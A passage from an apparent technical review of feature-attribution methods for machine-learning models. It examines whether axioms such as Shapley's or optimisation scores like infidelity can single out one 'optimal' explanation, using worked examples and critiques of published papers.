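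The choice of groups can also change the scores of features outside them. *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (Zheng, Deng and Zhang) studies conflicts that arise when a group's attribution differs from the sum of its members' attributions, and notes that earlier methods gave little theoretical guidance on how to form groups. For the model 6·x1·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), the Shapley value gives each feature 2. Treating x1 and x2 as one group leaves two players, which each get 3, so x3's score rises by half although neither the model nor the input has changed. Grouping only some of the features in an interaction can therefore create a new disagreement about the scores of the others.

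One could instead report interactions as separate items, without dividing them or merging the features. The explanation of h above would be 3 for x1 and x2 together, 1 for x2 and x3 together, and 2 for x3 alone. *GRANITE* can allow pairs and search only for regions that remove interactions among three or more features. In one of its examples, the sign of X3 determines both the effect of X1 and which feature X1 interacts with. A single split at X3 = 0 leaves two regions, each described by one single-feature effect and one pair. Reporting interactions separately keeps more of the model's structure than a list of single-feature scores, but the explanation can become very long. A model with twenty features has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible triples. The terms still depend on the reference, as they did for f.

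The number of regions can grow in a similar way. *GRANITE* works best when effects change abruptly, as they do between working days and weekends, and may need many regions when they change smoothly. A single smooth interaction is manageable. If x1 and x2 are independent and spread evenly over a range, splitting the range of x2 in half cuts the variance of the interaction x1·x2 to a quarter within each half. But if a model contains ten such products of separate pairs, splitting for all of them takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 regions. Each region needs its own explanation, and Laberge and colleagues acknowledge that this asks more of readers, but consider it necessary for a faithful account.

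Explanations that name a set of features, with no scores, do not have to divide an interaction. A set is provably sufficient if fixing its features keeps the model's classification the same however the other features vary within a permitted range. Suppose the three-feature model accepts any case with an output of at least 2. For the input (1, 1, 1), x3 alone is sufficient, and so are x1 and x2 together. The usual algorithm starts with all the features and deletes them one at a time as long as the rest remain sufficient. Deleting x3 first leaves {x1, x2}, while deleting x1 and then x2 leaves {x3}. Both sets are minimal, so the same algorithm can give different explanations depending on the order of deletion.

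Asking for the smallest sufficient set would select {x3}, but interactions between features make that set hard to find in large models. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher et al., 2026) studies networks that are sums of smaller networks, each of which takes only some of the features as input. If each smaller network takes a single feature, the number of checks needed to find the smallest set grows only in proportion to the number of features, where each check is a proof that the classification holds over a whole range of inputs. The paper proves that if the smaller networks can combine even a fixed, limited number of features, the problem is as hard in the worst case as for a general network, and no polynomial number of checks is enough under standard assumptions of complexity theory.

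The problem becomes manageable again if the interactions are sparse and overlap little. Refaeli and colleagues also offer a stricter definition of sufficiency that is easier to compute, in which an omitted feature may take a different value in each smaller network. Any set that passes this test is also sufficient in the ordinary sense, but a smaller sufficient set may exist. Suppose an omitted feature x2 appears in two terms, which equal −2 and 3 when x2 is 0, and 3 and −2 when x2 is 1. Their sum is always 1, so the output stays positive. The stricter test allows both terms to be −2 at once, for a sum of −4, so it rejects a set that is sufficient in the ordinary sense. In experiments on nine benchmarks, Refaeli and colleagues' methods still found considerably smaller sets than earlier algorithms.

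Some disagreement may also be worth keeping. Laberge and colleagues note that their approach is based on the assumption that more agreement is better, although other researchers have used disagreement to detect irregularities in models and data. When they cannot divide the data into regions, they recommend showing partial dependence, SHAP and permutation importance side by side. A feature that ranks second by one method and nowhere near the top by another, as the working day did, almost certainly acts through other features, and a reader who saw only one ranking could not tell.

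## Whether axioms can single out one explanation

Instead of comparing methods after the fact, researchers can decide in advance what a good attribution must be like and then look for a method that qualifies. They call such requirements axioms. The resulting argument for a single optimal explanation is short:

1. A good attribution satisfies certain axioms.
2. Exactly one method satisfies all of them.
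3. That method is therefore optimal.

The second step usually rests on a theorem from Shapley's 1953 paper. According to *Feature Importance* (2023), a statistics paper critical of Shapley values, most papers that use these values cite the axioms behind the theorem.

### Shapley's four axioms

Shapley's theorem is about games in which players form groups. A function v gives the payoff v(S) that each group S can earn, and a rule divides the payoff of the full group among the players. The axioms restrict the rule:

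- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the payoff of the full group.
- **Symmetry:** two players who add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- **Null player:** a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- **Additivity:** if one game always pays the sum of what two others pay, each player's share in it is the sum of that player's shares in the other two.

Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies all four, the Shapley value.

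The three-feature model f = 3·x1·x2 + 2·x3 shows how the axioms force this result. The features are the players, absent features are set to 0, and each of the model's two terms is treated as a separate game. In the game 3·x1·x2, x3 is a null player and gets 0. By symmetry x1 and x2 get equal shares, and by efficiency the shares add up to 3, so each gets 1.5. In the game 2·x3, the other two features are null players and x3 gets 2. Additivity then gives (1.5, 1.5, 2) for the whole model. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) sets out the general proof, which works in much the same way. Every game is a weighted sum of simple games that have value 1 if a particular set of players is present and 0 otherwise. The other axioms determine the shares in each simple game, and additivity combines them.

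All four axioms are necessary. Without any one of them, other rules become possible, and they can rank the features differently.

| Axiom given up | A rule that satisfies the other three | Attribution for f | Top feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Occlusion | (3, 3, 2) | x1 and x2 |
| Symmetry | Add the features in the fixed order x1, x2, x3 | (0, 3, 2) | x2 |
| Null player | Divide the total equally | (1.67, 1.67, 1.67) | All tie |
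| Additivity | Divide the total in proportion to the occlusion scores (or use the Shapley value if these sum to zero) | (1.875, 1.875, 1.25) | x1 and x2 |

Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, claimed that their other axioms made symmetry redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) give a counterexample in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. For the model x1·x2·x3, adding the features in a fixed order assigns the whole output to x3 and still satisfies Lundberg and Lee's other axioms. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) restores a form of symmetry and proves that the SHAP values are then unique.

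### From a model to a game

The theorem guarantees one set of Shapley values for each game, but a model can be turned into many games, because someone has to choose what it outputs for a group of features when the others are absent. For f, replacing the baseline of zeros with an average over the data moves x3 from first place to last, yet each set of Shapley values satisfies all four axioms for its own game.

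Sundararajan and Najmi list several published ways of doing this, including a fixed baseline, random baselines, conditional averages, and retraining the model on every subset of features. They conclude that this variety makes the uniqueness result "meaningless" as a justification for any one version.

They also show that an axiom can hold for the game and fail for the model. Suppose a model outputs y² and ignores a second feature, x. In nearly all the data, x is 1 and y is equally often 1 or 2, but one rare case has x = 5 and y = 5. The output for this case is 25 and the average output is about 2.5, which leaves 22.5 to explain. With conditional averages, learning either value is enough to identify the case, so each feature gets 11.25. x is not a null player in the game, because it carries information about y, but an auditor who reads the attribution would wrongly conclude that the model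 uses x. The same thing happened with a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of ten features. Conditional Shapley values gave credit to the other seven, while Shapley values with a fixed baseline gave them none.

Someone also has to decide which features count as players. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, consider a dataset that contains two copies of a feature. If a model outputs 3·A·B, where A and B are independently −1 or 1, their conditional Shapley values are 1.5 each when both are 1. If the data also has a column C that always equals B, and C counts as a player, A gets 2 while B and C get 0.5 each. B's score falls by two-thirds although the predictions are the same. B could be a protected attribute such as gender, and Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness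 audits of the same function could differ for this reason alone.

An explanation also depends on which of the model's outputs it explains. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) compared explanations of a model's probability, its log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) and its final yes-or-no decision. The explanations could differ in the sign of a feature's contribution and in which feature mattered most.

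These results count against Sarpong and Commey's view that asking which attribution is correct amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. Two people can accept the same axioms and still get conflicting Shapley values, because the axioms do not determine the baseline, the players or the output.

### Rival uniqueness theorems

Integrated gradients has a uniqueness argument of its own. The original paper, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), considers path methods, which add up a feature's gradients along some path from the baseline to the input. It argues that these are the only methods that satisfy four axioms:

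- **Completeness**, which is efficiency under another name.
- **Linearity**, which extends additivity to weighted sums of models.
- **Sensitivity(b)**, the null player axiom applied to the model itself.
- **Implementation invariance**, by which two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions.

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) reports that other practical path methods satisfy all the axioms, including symmetry, which was supposed to single out the straight path that integrated gradients uses. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) discusses counterexamples to the original claims and replaces those claims with four new sets of axioms that do single out the method.

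Sundararajan and Najmi found that when features are continuous, infinitely many methods satisfy Shapley's four axioms. Adding the axiom that changing a feature's units should not change its attribution still leaves a choice between integrated gradients and Baseline Shapley, the version of Shapley with a fixed baseline. One more axiom can decide between them, but which method it selects depends on which axiom is added.

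Proportionality selects integrated gradients. This axiom requires attributions to be proportional to the feature values when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. For (x1 + x2)³ at (5, 1), integrated gradients gives 180 and 36, a ratio of five to one, while Baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46.

The axiom of demand monotonicity selects Baseline Shapley. It requires that if raising a feature never lowers the output, raising it should not lower its attribution. Integrated gradients violates this for a model that outputs the smaller of x1 and x2, with x2 = 1 and a baseline of zeros. When x1 is 0.5, integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 0.5 to x1. When x1 rises to 5, the output rises to 1, but x1's attribution falls to 0 because x2 is now the smaller feature along the whole path. Baseline Shapley raises x1's attribution from 0.25 to 0.5 for the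 same change.

Both additional axioms look reasonable. Each method is the only one that satisfies its own list of axioms, so the argument from axioms would make both methods optimal, even though they conflict. Choosing between them therefore requires a reason why an explanation should satisfy one list rather than the other.

### What additivity has to do with explaining

Most of the axioms have some intuitive appeal. Few people would want to credit a feature that a model ignores, or to treat two interchangeable features differently. Additivity is harder to justify, because it constrains the explanation of one model using explanations of other models that may exist only in the proof. Yet it has a large effect. In the table above, the Shapley value ranks x3 first, while the rule that gives up only additivity ranks x1 and x2 first.

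Sundararajan and Najmi defend linearity by arguing that an attribution forces a model into a linear form and should therefore preserve any linear structure the model already has. This is convincing for a random forest, whose output is the average of its trees' outputs, because it would be odd if the forest's explanation were not the average of the trees' explanations. The argument is weaker when the parts being added have no separate role in the model. It also doesn't determine which output should be additive, since a sum of log-odds is not a sum of probabilities.

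*Feature Importance* raises a similar doubt about efficiency, questioning why importance should add up at all when features interact. It also asks what a Shapley value of 7.2 means. The 1.5 that x1 gets in the three-feature model shows the difficulty, because switching features between their baseline and actual values can change the output by 1, 2, 3 or 5, but never by 1.5. To interpret the 1.5, a reader has to know that it is an average over the orders in which features can be added.

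Axioms also have consequences their supporters may not want. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) proves that the most direct extension of the Shapley axioms to models with several outputs requires explaining each output separately, so any explanation that links the outputs must break an axiom. The paper presents this as a conditional result and leaves open whether to give up joint explanations or the axioms.

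*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) goes further and rejects Shapley values as fundamentally flawed because they can give zero to relevant features and non-zero scores to irrelevant ones. A feature is relevant in this sense if it belongs to some minimal sufficient set. Suppose a model outputs 1 if x1 or x2 is 1, and the case is (1, 0). The value of x1 is sufficient by itself, so x2 is irrelevant. If both features are independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, the Shapley values are 0.375 for x1 and −0.125 for x2. The negative score reflects the fact that the output is less likely to be 1 when x2 is 0 and x1 is unknown. The example shows that Shapley values are a poor guide to sufficiency. It shows a general flaw only if a good attribution must track sufficiency, which is another axiom that needs a defence.

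### Questions that complete and linear attributions cannot answer

Even if everyone accepted the axioms, people might not learn what they want to know from the resulting attributions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines questions about how a model behaves near a case, such as whether its output would rise if an applicant's income rose slightly. It considers whether a user could tell from the attribution alone which of two possible behaviours the model has.

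Their main theorem has three conditions:

- The method is complete and linear. Linearity here means only that if the model is a sum of one function per feature, each feature gets the attribution its own function would get alone.
- The feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline gives some probability to nearby values that lie outside the neighbourhood the question is about.
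- The range of possible models is rich enough. It includes models that show either behaviour inside the neighbourhood and follow any two-piece linear function outside it. Many ordinary neural networks qualify.

Under these conditions, the sensitivity and specificity of any rule that uses the attribution to judge which of two behaviours a model has add up to at most 1, the sum a coin toss achieves. Sensitivity here is the rule's lowest probability of a correct verdict among models with one behaviour, and specificity is its lowest among models with the other.

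A model with one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1 shows why. Completeness alone fixes the attribution at f(1) − f(0). If one model outputs x and another rises from 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.5 and then falls to 1 at x = 1, both get an attribution of 1, although a slight increase in x raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. An attribution of zero can also mislead, because a model can return to its baseline output and still be very sensitive to the feature at that point. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility criteria for clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that a criterion had no effect.

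A worst-case theorem doesn't rule out methods that usually work, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They tested whether methods could tell if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, chose twenty test cases per dataset, and found the true answers by varying one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance. This is strong evidence against using SHAP or integrated gradients for these two tasks, but it doesn't show that they fail at what they are defined to do, which is to divide up the difference between the model's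 output and its output at a baseline.

The theorem applies to SHAP and integrated gradients because both are complete and linear. Two recent papers misreport it. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, and Sarpong and Commey describe it as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

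*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) extends this line of work to other methods. An explanation counts as informative here if it narrows down the model's possible outputs on a random sample of other cases more than the prediction alone does. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, but informative if the depth has a known limit. SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the case, so a tree of unlimited depth can give any outputs on a finite sample of other cases without changing the SHAP values. Gradients are also uninformative when they can change arbitrarily fast.

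An explanation can be correct but uninformative. For an additive model, SHAP recovers each feature's term exactly, relative to that term's average. Yet Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative when those terms can be trees of unlimited depth. In that case, an explanation that is correct for one applicant reveals nothing about how the model treats others.

### Requirements that no method can meet together

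*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) shows that two reasonable requirements, recourse and robustness, are inconsistent with each other. An attribution provides recourse if it points in the direction of a change that would give the person a good enough outcome, whenever such a change is within their means. It is robust if it varies continuously, so that very similar people never get abruptly different explanations.

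Fokkema and colleagues prove that for any reasonable measure of what the person gains from a change in output, some continuous model has no attribution with both properties. The result requires the permitted inputs to include a line segment longer than the largest change the person can make.

The conflict already appears with f = x². Suppose a person can change x by at most 1 and wants to raise the output by at least 0.5. Above x = 0.25, only increasing x achieves this, so the attribution must be positive. Below x = −0.25, only decreasing x does, so the attribution must be negative. A continuous attribution must therefore be zero somewhere between these points, where it gives the person no direction even though moving either way would work. SmoothGrad, for example, gives 2x, so it fails at x = 0.

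The conflict does not arise for every model. If the inputs that lead to acceptance form a convex region, meaning one without dents or gaps, the direction to the nearest accepted input provides recourse and varies continuously. For other models, Fokkema and colleagues suggest reporting a set of directions, which can change more smoothly than a single one. At x = 0 the set would contain both "increase" and "decrease". This gives up the idea of one explanation, which seems right here because reporting only one direction would hide an equally good option.

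Caraker and colleagues prove a different impossibility result for models retrained on correlated features. If two equally good models rank a pair of features in opposite orders, no single ranking of the pair can be faithful to both. They propose averaging SHAP values over many models and reporting ties. This may help someone who wants to know about the training procedure, but an applicant refused by one model needs an explanation of that model.

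### What axioms can still rule out

Axioms remain useful for rejecting methods. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of Deep SHAP, which applies the Shapley value to a network layer by layer. For x1·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), it gives (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) if the network multiplies x1 and x2 first, and (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) if it multiplies x2 and x3 first. The function is the same in both cases and symmetric in all three features, so Deep SHAP violates both implementation invariance and symmetry. This is a fault if the attribution is meant to describe the function, because it should not then depend on the order of multiplication. But implementation invariance would be the wrong axiom for an explanation of the network's mechanism, which should include that order.

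Users with a narrow question can often bypass attributions and run the model instead. For example, running f with x1 returned to 0 shows that the output is 2 instead of 5. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that repeated evaluations can detect whether a model is sensitive to a feature as reliably as one likes, if there is a known limit on how fast its output can change. A few evaluations may be enough for a single feature, but the number grows exponentially when several features can vary together. In their example, a user wants to know whether changes of up to 5% in ten pixels, such as those of a watermark on an X-ray, can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 evaluations would detect such sensitivity over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. But the user must already suspect the watermark, and an attribution that highlights it can be a reason to run the test.

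## Optimal as the best score on chosen measures

Axioms can only accept or reject a method. A numerical score can rank any two explanations, and it gives "optimal" an exact meaning. Let Q be a score for which lower is better, and let E be the set of explanations under consideration. An explanation e* in E is optimal if

Q(e*) ≤ Q(e) for every e in E.

Someone has to choose both Q and E. After that, it is a mathematical question whether there is one optimum, several or none.

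For the earlier three-feature model f = 3·x1·x2 + 2·x3, let E contain every possible attribution and let Q be infidelity, the mean squared gap between predicted and observed output changes. The only optimum is (3, 3, 2) if the test removes one feature at a time and (1.5, 1.5, 3.5) if it removes pairs. If the test gives equal weight to all seven possible removals, the only optimum is (1.875, 1.875, 2.375), which predicts none of the seven output changes exactly. If it always removes all three features, every attribution whose values add up to 5 is optimal.

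### Familiar methods as best local fits

People who explain a model with LIME or SHAP seldom think of themselves as choosing a score. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that they are choosing one all the same. Each of the eight methods they studied fits a simple model g to the complex model f around an input x0:

g* = argmin E[ ℓ(f, g, x0, ξ) ], over all g in G, with ξ drawn from Z.

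Here ξ is a random change to the input. Its distribution Z defines the neighbourhood, meaning how much each altered input counts. G is a class of simple models (linear ones, for these methods), and the loss ℓ measures how badly g matches f. The weights of the best-matching model, g*, are the explanation.

| Method | Neighbourhood | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME (LIME with continuous noise) | Input plus random noise | Outputs |
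| SmoothGrad | Input plus random noise | Gradients |
| Plain gradient | The same, as the noise shrinks to nothing | Gradients |
| Integrated gradients | Input multiplied by a random number from 0 to 1 | Gradients |
| Gradient times input | Input multiplied by a number very close to 1 | Gradients |
| LIME | Features switched on and off, with more weight on copies close to the input | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Features switched on and off, with weights that yield Shapley values | Outputs |
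| Occlusion | One feature singled out at a time | Outputs |

SmoothGrad, for example, reports the average of f's gradients across the neighbourhood. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so its best match to those gradients is their average. Some other methods, such as DeepLIFT, don't fit the scheme. According to Han and colleagues, the eight methods that fit it disagree because each gives the best answer to a different fitting problem.

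None of them can be best everywhere. Under the paper's "no free lunch" theorem, however well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its largest loss is at least a certain size. That size is the smallest worst-case loss that any model in G can achieve over all inputs. In the three-feature model, for example, no weighted sum of x1, x2 and x3 comes closer than 1 to f on all eight combinations of zeros and ones. Every linear explanation is therefore off by at least 1 on some input, and that error counts in any neighbourhood that includes the input. Han and colleagues conclude that it is "futile" to look for the best explanation without specifying a neighbourhood.

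The theorem guarantees only that a bad neighbourhood exists, and that neighbourhood may not matter to anyone. If f is linear, the guaranteed loss is zero. An experiment on a neural network that predicts countries' life expectancy is more informative. The researchers disturbed the features that each method ranked lowest, so a small change in the output counted in the method's favour. When they set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. Both disturbances are in common use, and the choice between them largely determines which methods score best.

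Han and colleagues offer a rule for narrowing the choice. If the model to be explained is linear, a good method should recover it. For continuous data, SmoothGrad, C-LIME and the plain gradient pass, while the other five methods return each weight multiplied by its input. The rule therefore favours the weights alone, whereas Koenen and Wright treated the weights multiplied by the inputs as the ideal. Han and colleagues also note that a slight change to the loss would make integrated gradients return the weights, so its failure comes from the form of its output rather than from an error about the model.

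The rule counts more against methods that only switch features on and off. Suppose a model outputs the sine of a continuous feature, and the feature equals π for the input being explained. The output is 0 whether the feature is on or off, so these methods give the feature no importance, although almost any other value would change the output.

### A claim to be best on ten measures

Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, claim to have derived an explanation that is optimal on ten faithfulness measures at once, and they offer it as a substitute for the missing ground truth. Four of the measures, as they define them, test whether summed attributions correlate with the output changes when features are removed. The other six test only the features' ranking. They assume that some attribution gives the best possible correlation for every collection of removals, and from this they derive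 that it is best on all ten measures.

No such attribution exists for the three-feature model. A perfect correlation requires x1 and x2 to have equal scores above x3's when the test removes single features, but requires x3 to score above both when it removes pairs. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to models with this kind of interaction.

Guo and colleagues train a network to produce attributions. It first learns to imitate explanations from existing methods, after a filter has removed those that score poorly on any of the ten measures. It then learns to maximise the correlation directly. They compared the network, DeepFaith, with 8 to 14 other methods on twelve tasks with images, text and tables, and ranked all the methods on each measure. DeepFaith had the best average rank on every task, though it tied with other methods on two. A method that ranked first on all ten measures would have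 an average rank of 1, and DeepFaith's averages ranged from 1.8 to 4.4.

Some of the competing methods were weak because Guo and colleagues ran LIME and KernelSHAP with ten samples each, far too few for a stable estimate with many features. A method can also rank well despite a poor score. For one of the image classifiers, DeepFaith's faithfulness correlation was 0.026, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation.

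### A network that combines eight explanations

Mamalakis, Mamalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Solving the enigma*, set out to resolve disagreement by constructing what they call a unique, optimal explanation. Their "explanation optimizer" works on image classifiers in five steps:

1. Run eight existing methods on the same prediction, among them the plain gradient, DeepLIFT, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, and set all negative attributions to zero.
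2. Compute a weighted average of the eight results. A method's weight is 0.6 times its faithfulness plus 0.4 divided by its complexity, both averaged over ten sample cases and rescaled.
3. Feed the eight explanations and the weighted average into a neural network, which outputs a single new explanation.
4. Produce a second version at twice the resolution.
5. Train the network to minimise a loss with three terms.

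The loss is

−0.5 · faithfulness + 0.3 · complexity + 0.2 · dissimilarity.

Faithfulness is the correlation between summed attributions and output changes, measured over 70 random removals with a black baseline. Complexity is the entropy of the attributions, which is lowest when one feature has all the importance and highest when every feature has an equal share. The last term measures how far the new explanation differs from the weighted average.

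Mamalakis and colleagues tested the optimizer on two classifiers. The three-dimensional one used brain scans of 596 people to detect whether a fold called the paracingulate sulcus was present, with about 75% accuracy on validation data. The two-dimensional one sorted small photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten classes, such as cats and trucks, with just over 80% accuracy. The paper reports that the optimizer's faithfulness was 155% higher than the best single method's on the scans and 63% higher on the photographs.

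The large percentage gain is easy to overrate because the absolute scores are very low. The average correlation was just over 0.20 on the scans and 0.17 on the photographs. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for about 4% of the variation in the output changes. The scores may be low partly because of the measure itself, since Miró-Nicolau and colleagues found that it gave low scores even to explanations they had built to be perfect.

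The 63% figure also conflicts with the paper's own scores. In the text, DeepLIFT SHAP, the runner-up on the photographs, averages 0.07. An increase from 0.07 to 0.17 is about 143%, while a 63% increase would reach only 0.11. Rounding can't explain the difference. It's unclear which number is wrong, so the 63% figure can't be used, even though it may understate the optimizer's advantage.

Complexity hardly changed. It was 9.34 on the photographs, against 9.38 for the simplest of the eight methods, and just under 12.15 on the scans. The scan explanations were not simple in any ordinary sense. If the entropy uses the natural logarithm, a score of 12.15 corresponds to importance spread evenly over about 189,000 of a scan's 262,144 points, and an even spread over all of them would score 12.48.

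The deeper problem is that the researchers judged the optimizer by the two measures they had trained it to improve, while the eight other methods had no such training. The scores come from test cases, so the network did learn something general about how to score well, and the result shows that none of the eight methods had reached the best attainable score. The researchers tested no other measure of faithfulness, so it remains open whether the new explanations are more faithful in any other sense.

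Mamalakis and colleagues added the third term in the loss, similarity to existing methods' explanations, partly to keep the network away from trivial solutions such as noise. If noise-like explanations can score well on the other two terms, faithfulness and complexity, then those measures don't fully capture what makes an explanation good. The similarity term fixes this by tying the result to the existing methods, but the disagreement among those methods was the original problem.

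As further support, the paper notes that the optimizer highlights the region where the fold usually lies, and that it highlights the whole aeroplane while other methods highlight only the nose or the tail. This is evidence only that the explanations are plausible, because a classifier that gets about a quarter of the scans wrong may well be using the wrong region.

The procedure also does not guarantee a unique explanation. It outputs one map per case, as each of the eight methods does, but a different loss, starting point or learning rate could produce a different map. Mamalakis and colleagues say they were inspired by the economist Herbert Simon's idea of "satisficing", which means settling for a solution that is good enough, and this term describes their result better than "optimal" does.

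### Mixing explanations with exact weights

In *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024) combine existing explanations in a way that does reach a true optimum, though over a smaller set. They take k attributions of the same prediction and mix them:

φ^ω = ω1·φ¹ + … + ωk·φᵏ, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1.

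Mixes of this kind are called convex combinations. For infidelity, finding the best one is an easy problem. Each method makes some error on each removal, and the error of the mix is the same weighted average of those errors. The infidelity of the mix is therefore

Q(φ^ω) = Σ ωᵢ·ωⱼ·Mᵢⱼ, summed over all i and j,

where Mᵢⱼ is the average product of the errors of methods i and j. Minimising such an expression under these constraints is a quadratic program, and standard software can find its global minimum quickly. A method earns weight by making small errors or by making errors that cancel those of the others.

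Mixing the three-feature model's two most extreme attributions, (3, 3, 2) from occlusion and (0, 0, 2) from adding each feature alone, gives (3w, 3w, 2), where w is the weight on occlusion. The infidelity of this mix is 6(1 − w)² if the test removes one feature and 18w² − 24w + 9 if it removes two.

| Weight on occlusion | Mix | Infidelity, one feature removed | Infidelity, two removed |
|---|---|---|---|
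| 0 | (0, 0, 2) | 6 | 9 |
| 1/2 | (1.5, 1.5, 2) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2/3 | (2, 2, 2) | 0.67 | 1 |
| 1 | (3, 3, 2) | 0 | 3 |

With one feature removed, the best mix is (3, 3, 2), which ranks x1 and x2 first. With two removed, it is (2, 2, 2), which ties all three features. Each is provably optimal for its own measure, but the second is optimal only among the mixes, because (1.5, 1.5, 3.5) has an infidelity of 0 on that test. No mix can produce those values, since both of the explanations being mixed give x3 a value of 2. Decker and colleagues acknowledge this limit and warn that a weakness common to all the methods can carry over to the mix.

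The theorem behind the "provable" improvement in the title states that the infidelity of a mix equals the weighted average of the methods' infidelities minus a term that measures how much the methods' predictions differ from those of the mix. For (2, 2, 2) with two features removed, the weighted average is (2/3)·3 + (1/3)·9 = 5 and the second term is 4, so the mix has an infidelity of 1, as in the table. A mix is therefore never worse than the weighted average of its methods, but it can be worse than the best of them. With one feature removed, an equal mix has an infidelity of 1.5, while occlusion alone has 0. The optimal mix can't be worse than the best method, but this follows without the theorem, because giving one method all the weight is among the options.

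In practice, the researchers have to estimate the weights from a limited number of removals. They prove that the resulting loss of quality shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of that number. In their experiments, they chose the weights for each image using 50 random alterations and tested the result on 200 new ones. The table gives infidelity on ImageNet photographs for five networks and seven methods, with attributions rescaled before mixing.

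| Network | Best single method | Plain average | Optimal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.604 | 2.661 | 2.390 |
| ResNet18 | 2.916 | 2.928 | 2.595 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.478 | 0.479 | 0.443 |
| DeiT | 0.385 | 0.449 | 0.335 |
| SwinT | 0.367 | 0.377 | 0.335 |

The optimal mix was 7% to 13% better than the best single method, which could be identified only after running them all. Plain averaging, which is a search for consensus, never beat the best single method. The weights in the optimal mix varied so much between images that a method could get nearly all the weight for one prediction and none for the next.

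Decker and colleagues went further than Mamalakis and colleagues in testing their explanations on measures they had not optimised for. The gains persisted when they replaced pixels with zeros or the image's average colour instead of a blurred copy, but not all of them persisted on ROAD, a test that removes the top-ranked pixels and measures how much the network's confidence falls. With the top 10% of pixels removed from images classified by ResNet18, the mix optimised for infidelity scored −2.66, where lower is better, while guided backpropagation, one of the methods in the mix, scored −3.09. A mix optimised for robustness, meaning that the explanation changes little when the input changes slightly, scored best, at −3.36.

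So optimising a combined explanation for one measure of faithfulness can make it score worse on another measure than one of the explanations it combines. In that experiment, stability was the better guide to ROAD, even though it doesn't test how the model responds when pixels are removed. Stability would be a poor guide by itself, because an explanation that stays the same for every input is perfectly stable.

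The same quadratic program can minimise a weighted sum of several measures. Decker and colleagues recommend adding infidelity and instability with equal weights as a default, and this compromise was usually best or second best. For the mixing example, adding the two versions of infidelity with equal weights gives (2.25, 2.25, 2). Other weights give every mix between (2, 2, 2) and (3, 3, 2), so in this example choosing an optimum just means choosing weights. Equal weights are not neutral either, because the same weight gives infidelity more influence on DenseNet121, where the seven methods' infidelities differ by about 0.5, than on DeiT, where they differ by less than 0.2.

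### Faithfulness against simplicity

*What Makes a Good Explanation?*, a 2022 review of the properties of explanations, describes a tension between faithfulness and simplicity. An explanation that leaves things out is easier to understand and usually less accurate. The standard way to handle this is to minimise a weighted sum, such as

infidelity + λ · (number of features with a nonzero score),

where λ is the price of naming one more feature. The optimal explanations of the three-feature model at four prices are:

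| λ | Test removes one feature | Test removes two features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (3, 3, 2) | (1.5, 1.5, 3.5) |
| 1.5 | (3, 3, 0) | (2, 0, 4) or (0, 2, 4) |
| 2.5 | (3, 3, 0) | (0, 0, 5) |
| 4 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 5) |

At λ = 2.5 the two optimal explanations share no features. At λ = 1.5 two explanations tie for the best score on the second test. At λ = 4 the explanation that scores best on the first test contains no features. Rewarding simplicity thus magnifies the effect of the choice of test, because a small difference in score can determine whether a feature appears.

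A penalty per feature is hard to justify, since infidelity and length have no common unit. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) instead sets a limit, minimising the error of a linear explanation that uses at most k features. A reader can understand "at most five reasons" much more easily than a value of λ. But the optimum can be hard to find. On three of the paper's benchmarks, the exact solver ran out of time and returned only the best explanation it had found. For the Musk dataset, the calculations show that the lowest possible error is between 0.077 and 0.124, but not which explanation achieves it.

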